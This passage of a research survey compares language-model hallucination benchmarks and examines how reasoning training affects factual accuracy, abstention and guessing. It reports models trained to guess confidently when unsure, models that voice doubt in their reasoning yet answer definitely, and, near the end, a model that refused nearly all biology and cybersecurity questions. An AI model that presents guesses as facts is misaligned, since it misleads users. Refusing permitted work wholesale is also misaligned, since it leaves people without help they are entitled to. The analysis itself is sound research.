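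The score rises with both the share of claims that are correct and the number of correct claims. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 60.6 to 63.2 after the first stage and to 66.1 after distillation, while ordinary abstention training lowered it to 37.9. For Qwen3-8B, distillation added only 1.5 points. The gains from the teacher were modest, and they came after the student had already trained on labels for its own claims.

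## Does reasoning training make models less reliable on facts?

Reasoning before answering usually helps a model recall facts, but the training that teaches it to reason often makes it less likely to abstain. The overall effect on hallucination depends on the training recipe, the rewards and the test. For example, DeepSeek-R1 answers more SimpleQA questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model without reasoning, but a smaller share of the claims in its long answers are accurate.

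### Three training recipes

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, distinguish three ways to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model:

- **Examples, then reinforcement learning.** The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of long reasoning, a step known as a "cold start". The model then attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, logic and coding, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known result.
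- **Reinforcement learning alone.** The developer skips the examples. Such models are usually weaker, and developers mostly use them to generate reasoning examples for other models.
- **Reasoning traces alone.** The model trains on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, without reinforcement learning. This is text distillation, and DeepSeek used it to make its R1-Distill models.

Factual questions play little part in most of this training, so any effect on factual recall is largely a side effect.

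### Accuracy on short questions

Yao and colleagues compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning.

| Recipe | Counterpart and reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then RL | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
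| | GLM-4-9B, GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL alone | MiMo-7B-Base, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Traces alone | Qwen2.5-14B, R1-Distill | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
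| | Llama 3.1 8B, R1-Distill | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B, R1-Distill | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models in the first group improved on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost up to 30 points on TriviaQA. Among the models trained only on traces, the distilled Llama 8B lost 16 points on TriviaQA. The distilled 70B barely changed on that test but lost more than a fifth of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

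Yao and colleagues conclude that the full recipe generally reduces hallucination and the two shorter ones increase it. But they report only accuracy, even though their grading instructions distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Suppose V3 abstained on 10% of the SimpleQA questions and R1 on none. R1 would then have answered 71.5% of all the questions incorrectly and V3 66.2%, so R1 would hallucinate more despite its higher accuracy.

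The recipes are also hard to compare because Yao and colleagues trained none of the models, which have different histories. The Qwen3-32B row compares one model with its reasoning switched off and on, so it shows the benefit of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of reasoning training. R1 is compared with the finished V3 chat model because the base model was too expensive to run, whereas most of the models in the other two groups are compared with base models.

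Several of the changes are small, too. GLM-4-Z1-32B's gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA could easily be due to chance, even on a test that large. Averaged over both tests, four of the five models trained on traces lost less than three points. The data support a warning about reinforcement learning alone better than a general rule about distillation.

### Endless loops and mismatched answers

Two kinds of failure appeared only in the reasoning models. In "flaw repetition", the model repeats the same faulty idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation and never gave a final answer. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer contradicts the reasoning. A distilled Qwen model settled on the reference answer, Freddie Keppard, as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers in its reasoning,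 but gave Fred Hager as its final answer.

On TriviaQA, a judge model found repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and a mismatch in 4.3%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, trained with the full recipe, the figures were 5.8% and 1.0%. These failures can't explain all of DeepMath-Zero's 20.1-point drop in accuracy. It got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so the two patterns affected at most 12.5% of all questions.

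An endless loop is also a poor example of hallucination, because a model that never answers has failed without giving the user a false answer. Counting loops as hallucinations overstates how often the model misinforms people.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for DeepMath-Zero's lower score. Its weights changed almost 300 times less on average than those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose accuracy rose. DeepMath-Zero may still have most of the facts but fail to produce them.

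Yao and colleagues also measured calibration by asking each question ten times and taking the share of answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.6 to 12.0 points with GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose from 11.4 to 15.6 with DeepMath-Zero, from 11.0 to 18.3 with Qwen3-14B, and from 11.2 to 12.7 with the distilled Qwen 14B. The distilled Qwen 14B still ended up almost as well calibrated as GLM-4-Z1-32B, so the training recipe alone predicts calibration poorly.

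### Why other tests show more hallucination

Li and Ng (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, using three other tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. In the part of HaluEval that they used, the model must choose the correct answer from two options. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers.

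| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

R1 and the Llama model distilled from it did worse than their counterparts on all three tests. But the HaluEval scores can't reflect knowledge alone, because random guessing would score 50%, while the distilled Llama scored 14.6% and the ordinary Llama 36.7%. Unfinished or incorrectly formatted answers are likely causes of the low scores, since the instructions required models to put their reasoning and final answer between particular markers.

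OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The two models may differ in many ways besides reasoning, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that reasoning training increases hallucination.

Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly but R1 did not. Most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. They did not examine questions that only R1 got right, so this analysis shows how reasoning can go wrong but not how often it helps.

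Tests with long answers provide better evidence against R1. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used six sets of questions that call for detailed answers, such as short biographies. An automated system split each answer into claims and checked them against Google search results. R1's precision, the share of its claims that the search results supported, averaged 44.7%, against 55.0% for V3. R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer (27.0 against 30.7), so its lower precision didn't come with more supported detail. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, made more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5 32B (27.3 against 21.9), but its precision was lower (38.3% against 51.4%).

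The same model can produce all of these results. A SimpleQA question requires one fact, and reasoning gives the model more chances to recall it. A biography contains dozens of facts, and the model can include or omit uncertain ones. R1 could be better at recalling a particular date but worse at leaving out dates it is unsure of. It also hallucinates more than V3 on Vectara's summarisation test, where recall matters much less.

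### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's figures show a similar combination of better recall and more errors. Its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini gives results on PersonQA, an internal set of closed-book questions about people. The last two columns are based on the assumption that OpenAI's accuracy and "hallucination rate" are both shares of all questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct (C) | Wrong (W) | Abstained (A) | g |
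|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 30 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 80 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 75 |

The larger model, o3, answered more questions correctly than o1 but also gave twice as many wrong answers. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. If o3 had guessed as rarely as o1, its error rate would have been about 12%, lower than o1's. Weaker knowledge made o4-mini's error rate higher still.

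All three are reasoning models, and the figures show that two generations from one vendor can guess at very different rates. People often cite these figures as evidence that reasoning causes hallucination, but the comparison includes no non-reasoning model.

The guessing rates of OpenAI's later reasoning models on AA-Omniscience also rose and fell sharply between releases, which confirms this. OpenAI can evidently train a reasoning model to abstain but has not done so consistently.

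### Why reinforcement learning reduces abstention

The usual reward for a reasoning model treats an abstention like a wrong answer, which, as *TruthRL* found, teaches the model to guess.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four small Qwen and Llama models before and after training them on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They told the models to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On problems with no answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% after, and the other models also abstained much less.

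In one problem, someone erases one of several consecutive integers on a blackboard, and the solver is given the average of the rest. The researchers deleted the statement that the integers start at 1, which made the erased number impossible to determine. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, largely fixed this. The Qwen model's abstention rate rose from 8% to 85% on unanswerable mathematics and from 9% to 99% on SelfAware, a set of questions without known answers, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems.

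The near-perfect score on SelfAware may reflect excessive caution. Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics, so a model that also refused to answer simple factual questions would have scored just as well. About 13% of the modified problems they checked were not properly unanswerable, so training may sometimes have rewarded the model for abstaining on a problem it could have solved.

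*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Many of these questions leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. In the distilled R1 Llama 70B and s1.1, reasoning training reduced correct abstentions by 24% on average. Both models learned from reasoning traces, so this result is evidence about the third recipe.

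Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made the models abstain less often. All the versions descend from the same Llama model, so a difference in base models can't explain the drop.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain. Reasoning training seems to weaken the link between that signal and the decision to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, letting a model reason for longer raised its accuracy but generally reduced abstention further.

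These studies show that reasoning training can make models abstain less often, but they can't show how much it raises the guessing rate g on a test like AA-Omniscience. They test whether a model recognises that a question has no answer, as when it is asked for the dog's dose without the dog's weight. The guessing rate depends on whether a model recognises that it doesn't know an answer that someone else does, such as the founding year of Eliot, Maine.

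### One model with reasoning on and off

Many recent models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the model's stored knowledge. But both modes share the same training, so these comparisons measure the effect of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of being trained to reason.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with and without reasoning. "Fixed" answers were wrong without reasoning and right with it, and "broken" answers were the reverse. All figures are percentages of all questions.

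| Model | Correct without reasoning | Fixed | Broken | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 31.6 |
| 4B | 39.8 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| 8B | 52.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 56.4 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 62.8 |
| 32B | 61.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 65.1 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points at every model size. However, with reasoning on, the 8B model got 14% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Some of these changes may be random, since a model that samples its answers can answer the same question differently in the same mode. The net gain is therefore more reliable than the separate figures for answers gained and lost.

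The gain is surprising because a question about a single date gives a model nothing to work out step by step. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for it, the first of which is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning and 27.9% with real reasoning. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens stopped helping and then reduced recall.

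The second reason is that related facts help a model find the right one. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the researchers gave it the facts from its own reasoning, without the answer.

Facts that a model invents while reasoning can also lead it to a wrong final answer. On SimpleQA Verified, final answers were right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

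*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* supports the view that reasoning mainly helps with recall. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had apparently not stored. Gemini 3 Pro's recall improved by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. But the grading leaves out abstentions, so these results don't measure guessing.

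The evidence on guessing is mixed, as the AA-Omniscience results at different reasoning effort settings showed. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Its rates are hard to interpret because it often ran out of tokens before finishing at medium and high effort.

Reasoning can also reduce some errors and increase others within the same grounded task. In *HalluWorld* (2026), reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what the supplied material showed, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about causes and consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that the model can answer the first kind of question by reading carefully, but must predict what would happen next to answer the second, and longer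 reasoning gives it more room to make things up.

### Rewarding true statements

If rewards for mathematics and code cause part of the problem, rewarding factual accuracy should help. Li and Ng trained small models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions with accompanying Wikipedia passages. For the factual questions, a second model scored each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. Training then reinforced supported sentences and discouraged contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer was right.

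After training with a factual reward, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, while its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Some of the HaluEval gain may come from learning to answer in the required format, since the model started below chance. But the factual reward probably helped too, because this training did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data.

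For long answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning examples, then tried several rewards on it. The last column of the table shows how often a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
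| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer to a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes contained almost nothing about him, followed by a list of facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance fixed this but slightly reduced precision.

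Chen and colleagues followed the same broad recipe as R1, training on reasoning examples and then using reinforcement learning, but their training raised precision by 23 points. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than whether a model reasons. They didn't train a version without reasoning on the same reward, so the reasoning itself may have contributed little. They also used closely related automatic checkers for training and testing, without any human checks.

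Wang and colleagues reward reasoning only where it improves on a direct answer. For each question, their method groups answers given with and without reasoning and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose direct answers are right 80% of the time and reasoned ones 40%, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. In an evenly mixed group, the average reward is 0.2, so a correct reasoned answer is 0.8 above average. In a group of only reasoned answers, it would be 1.2 above average. Training with mixed groups therefore reinforces reasoning less on questions where it tends to reduce accuracy.

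The method improved accuracy on factual tests for two Qwen3 models and preserved their mathematical ability. But its reward counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it could make a model more accurate while still training it to guess when it doesn't know.

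## Do different tests rank the models the same way?

Tests of similar tasks rank models in a broadly similar order, but tests of different tasks can reverse that order. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed on 26% of the questions it did not get right, while Claude Opus 4.5 guessed on 60%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models on long answers with citations. Without web search, Haiku's hallucination rate was 79.5% and Opus's was 60.0%.

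Much of this reversal comes from the tests using different denominators. HalluHard mostly divides a model's unsupported claims by all the claims it makes, so a model gets no credit for declining questions. The closest measure on AA-Omniscience is errors as a share of answers given, W / (C + W). By that measure, Haiku was also worse on AA-Omniscience, at 55% against 42%.

Two models from mid-2026 rank differently depending on the measure, even within a single test. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that Z AI's GLM-5.2 answered 25.1% of questions correctly and guessed wrong on 28.1% of the rest. Claude Fable 5 answered 65% correctly and guessed wrong on 64% of the rest. Both therefore gave wrong answers to almost the same share of all questions, 21% for GLM-5.2 and 22% for Fable 5. But 46% of the answers GLM-5.2 gave were wrong, compared with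 26% of Fable 5's.

### Long answers with citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. One is about how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods, handles incomplete observations. Another language model reads each answer and writes a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

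Outside programming, an automated judge running on GPT-5 mini splits each response into single claims, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one response cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change. In programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds one.

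Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators on ten responses, which contained over 120 claims. The judge matched the humans' consensus on 97% of the references and 88% of the decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The two humans agreed on about 93% of each.

The table shows some of the hallucination rates, in percent.

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
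|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| GLM-4.7, reasoning | 77.1 | 59.2 | 67.7 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |

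A true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. Without search, a model has to remember both a fact and which paper or guideline contains it. Paper titles appear all over the web, but a paper's details are often only in its full text. On the research questions, 28% of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference, while 74% had content that the source didn't support.

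Long answers also make it harder to abstain. A model can answer a question about a date with "I don't know", but if it has to discuss a cancer treatment, it must write something, and every detail it adds needs a source. When Fan and colleagues asked some of the models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, the models abstained much more often than they did in long answers. They were also better at abstaining on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones, which fits the idea that abstention depends on whether a name seems familiar.

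Fan and colleagues cite a rate of about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, a test with long answers about well-documented topics, even without search. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the high rates on HalluHard, which is harder because it combines obscure material with citations and several turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came up again later in the conversation, so an early mistake can count against a model more than once.

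GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than Opus 4.5 without search but more with it. With search, only 6–7% of each model's research claims had faulty references, but the cited sources didn't support 52% of GPT-5.2's claims and 30% of Opus's. Some of that gap may come from the models' choice of sources. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias.

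### Vectara's summaries

Vectara's leaderboard is narrower and measures only whether a model adds anything to an article it has been asked to summarise. Its detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (consistent with the article), and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara sells HHEM and other tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so its measurements are more useful than its advice about which detector to use.

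The older version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and calculated hallucination rates on the 831 that every model had summarised. By August 2025, 27 models had rates between 0.6% and 2.0%, which made them hard to tell apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a rate of 1.9%, less than half that of Claude Opus 4.1 (4.2%), but few people would consider it the more reliable model in general.

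Vectara replaced the documents in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, like an extract from a technical manual that explains how a device chooses its boot mode. Rates rose, and the order changed as well:

| Model | Older documents (%) | Newer documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9 | 3.3 |
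| GPT-5 | 1.4 (high effort) | above 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4 | above 10 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | above 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3 | above 10 |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was half of Flash-Lite's on the older documents and at least three times Flash-Lite's on the newer ones. Google's then newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. Vectara changed the prompt as well as the documents, and either change could have affected the rankings. The new prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, and lets the model reply that it can't summarise the text.

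### The same summaries under different judges

A ranking can also change when different judges grade the same answers. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* graded the same summaries with HHEM and with the method from Google's FACTS Grounding, which averages the verdicts of three language models. Using judges from three vendors reduces the effect of any bias a judge has toward its own vendor's models. Vectara reported the results for each pair of judges. All figures are hallucination rates in percent.

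| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Every judge rated R1 worse than V3, but R1's hallucination rate was almost four times V3's with HHEM and about one and a half times V3's with the language models. HHEM also rated o1 worse than GPT-4o, while all three pairs of language models rated o1 better. GPT-4o graded its own summaries in two of the pairs, but the gap was the same half a percentage point in the third, so self-grading can't explain the reversal. That gap is only about five summaries in a thousand, and neither ranking of o1 and GPT-4o is reliable.

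The larger gap between R1 and V3 led to a closer look at what R1 was adding to its summaries. One article named the hosts of the television show *Weekly Idol*, and R1's summary called the show South Korean, which is true but not stated in the article. In other summaries, R1 described the film *Rio* as "animated" and changed the "plants" in a police report about a grow house to "cannabis".

For Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, five people reviewed 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged a hallucination in one model's summary but not the other's. They labelled a hallucination "benign" if general knowledge or common sense supported it and a reader would accept it.

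| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

R1 made more than twice as many additions as the other model, but nearly the same number of harmful ones. This suggests that most of R1's extra additions were acceptable. The sample includes only pairs on which HHEM judged the two models differently, so it can't show how often either model hallucinates overall.

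Whether those additions should count as hallucinations depends on the task. The usual definition for grounded tasks includes them, and a lawyer summarising a witness statement would want none of them, but someone reading a news digest wouldn't much mind being told that *Rio* is animated.

Judges differ most on these cases. HHEM agreed with the human reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries, while a language model that was asked only whether the summary contained hallucinations agreed on 14%. Telling the model to check sentence by sentence raised its agreement to 78%. Vectara presents the result as a reason to prefer HHEM, but the sample favors its detector. The reviewers found hallucinations in 46 of the 50 R1 summaries, so a judge that flagged every summary would have scored 92%.

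R1's training seems to have made it more likely to add helpful details. Its reasoning probably wasn't the cause, because when Vectara gave that reasoning to V3 and asked V3 to write the summary, V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%.

AA-Omniscience also changed judges in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall Intelligence Index, but AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so its scores could have changed more. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 on the Omniscience Index at its launch in June, but the accuracy and guessing rate published later imply a score of about 43. The new judge may account for the difference, so small differences between models tested before and after August are hard to interpret.

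### Google's FACTS tests

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on four kinds of task, which makes it easier to see whether one model is good at all of them:

- Parametric has 2,104 closed-book questions with answers in Wikipedia, chosen because open models found them hard.
- Search lets the model use a search tool.
- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images.
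- Grounding is an updated version of FACTS Grounding. In the original, which Google DeepMind (2024) introduced, documents run to 32,000 tokens, and users ask for summaries, answers or rewritten text.

The image test shows how the treatment of omissions affects a ranking. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. In one question, a user asks what the locomotive in a picture, a Mexican one, is and when it was introduced. The model named it correctly but gave the dates 1939 and 1945, while the reference answer is 1949. It failed because it left out the correct date and contradicted it.

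GPT-5 mini would rank first on a test that penalised only false statements, since it had the largest share of answers without a contradiction (65%, against 57% for Gemini 3 Pro). If only missing facts were penalised, Gemini 3 Pro would rank first because it had the best coverage (68%, against 59% for GPT-5 mini). When answers had to both avoid contradictions and cover the facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 47%.

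The headline "FACTS Score" is the average of the four accuracies, and it can hide large differences:

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
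| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 |

Opus 4.5 and o3 have nearly equal overall scores, but o3 answers almost twice as many closed-book questions correctly, and Opus stays within a supplied document far more reliably. The average would badly mislead someone choosing a model to summarise contracts.

### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The next table gives Spearman rank correlations calculated from the published results, with a low rate of hallucination or guessing counted as good. The AA-Omniscience figures are for the original questions and come mostly from the March 2026 leaderboard.

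| First measure | Second measure | Models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, no search | AA-Omniscience, W / (C + W) | 10 | 0.72 |
| HalluHard, no search | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10 | 0.71 |
| HalluHard, no search | AA-Omniscience, g | 10 | 0.01 |
| FACTS Parametric | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 9 | 0.70 |
| FACTS Grounding | Vectara, older documents | 10 | 0.70 |
| FACTS Grounding | FACTS Parametric | 15 | 0.28 |
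| FACTS Grounding | FACTS Search | 15 | 0.04 |
| FACTS Grounding | AA-Omniscience, g | 9 | −0.77 |

The correlations rest on few models, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between them are not meaningful, but the broad pattern is clear. Two tests of the same kind rank models fairly similarly, whether they are closed-book tests of what models know or grounded tests of how closely models keep to a document. A model's rank on a closed-book test is a poor predictor of its rank on a grounded one, even when the same team runs both.

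HalluHard without search behaves like a test of knowledge. Its ranking of the models agrees with their accuracy on AA-Omniscience and with the reliability of the answers they give, but not at all with their guessing rate (g). The comparison uses medium reasoning effort for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, to match HalluHard's defaults as closely as possible. It leaves out GPT-5 mini and nano because their settings may differ between the tests. Including them would lower the correlation with g to about −0.2.

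In the last row, the models that guessed least from memory seem to be the worst at keeping to a document. This pattern comes mostly from three Gemini models and GPT-5, which did well on FACTS Grounding but guessed a great deal on AA-Omniscience. Google wrote the FACTS test, but that is probably not the whole reason its models did well on it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also had the lowest hallucination rate of the ten shared models on Vectara's older documents.

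This result also depends heavily on GPT-5.1's reasoning setting. Replacing its guessing rate at high effort (51%) with its rate without reasoning (90%) weakens the correlation from −0.77 to −0.32.

### Settings that need to match

Before comparing two published rates, one should check that the testers ran the models in the same way. Some of these settings change a model's rate by more than the usual gap between competing models:

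| Setting | Model and test | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Claude Opus 4.5, HalluHard | 60.0 without, 30.2 with |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5, Vectara's older documents | 4.9 at minimal, 1.4 at high |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, HalluHard legal questions | 46.4 with none, 25.7 at high |
| Wording of the prompt | DeepSeek-V3, Vectara's older documents | 3.9 as usual, 1.5 with "Let's think step-by-step" |

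On Vectara's test, GPT-5 did much better than Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort but slightly worse at minimal effort. Opus 4.1 had a hallucination rate of 4.2%. More effort doesn't always help, though. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort and 33.5% at medium, and Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting. As effort rose, models wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

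The tests differ greatly in how they let models abstain. AA-Omniscience tells models to say when they don't know, and Vectara's newer prompt gives the exact sentence to use when a text can't be summarised. HalluHard asks for supported claims. A hallucination rate from a test that invites abstention should be compared only with rates from tests that do the same, taking into account how often each model answered. On Vectara's older documents, for example, Kimi K2's rate was only 1.1%, but it summarised 89.5% of them, while most models summarised nearly all.

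The system prompt, standing instructions a developer places before the user's question, can have the same kind of effect as the sentence added for DeepSeek-V3. Testers usually reach models through the vendor's programming interface, without the instructions the vendor uses in its own chat app. A company that adds its own system prompt, such as one telling the model always to be helpful, should expect different rates from the published ones and test its own configuration.

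Fallback models are a newer complication. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, answers some questions for Claude Fable 5, so a tester has to decide which model's answers to count. Artificial Analysis counts the fallback model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that also counted the fallback model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. It found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

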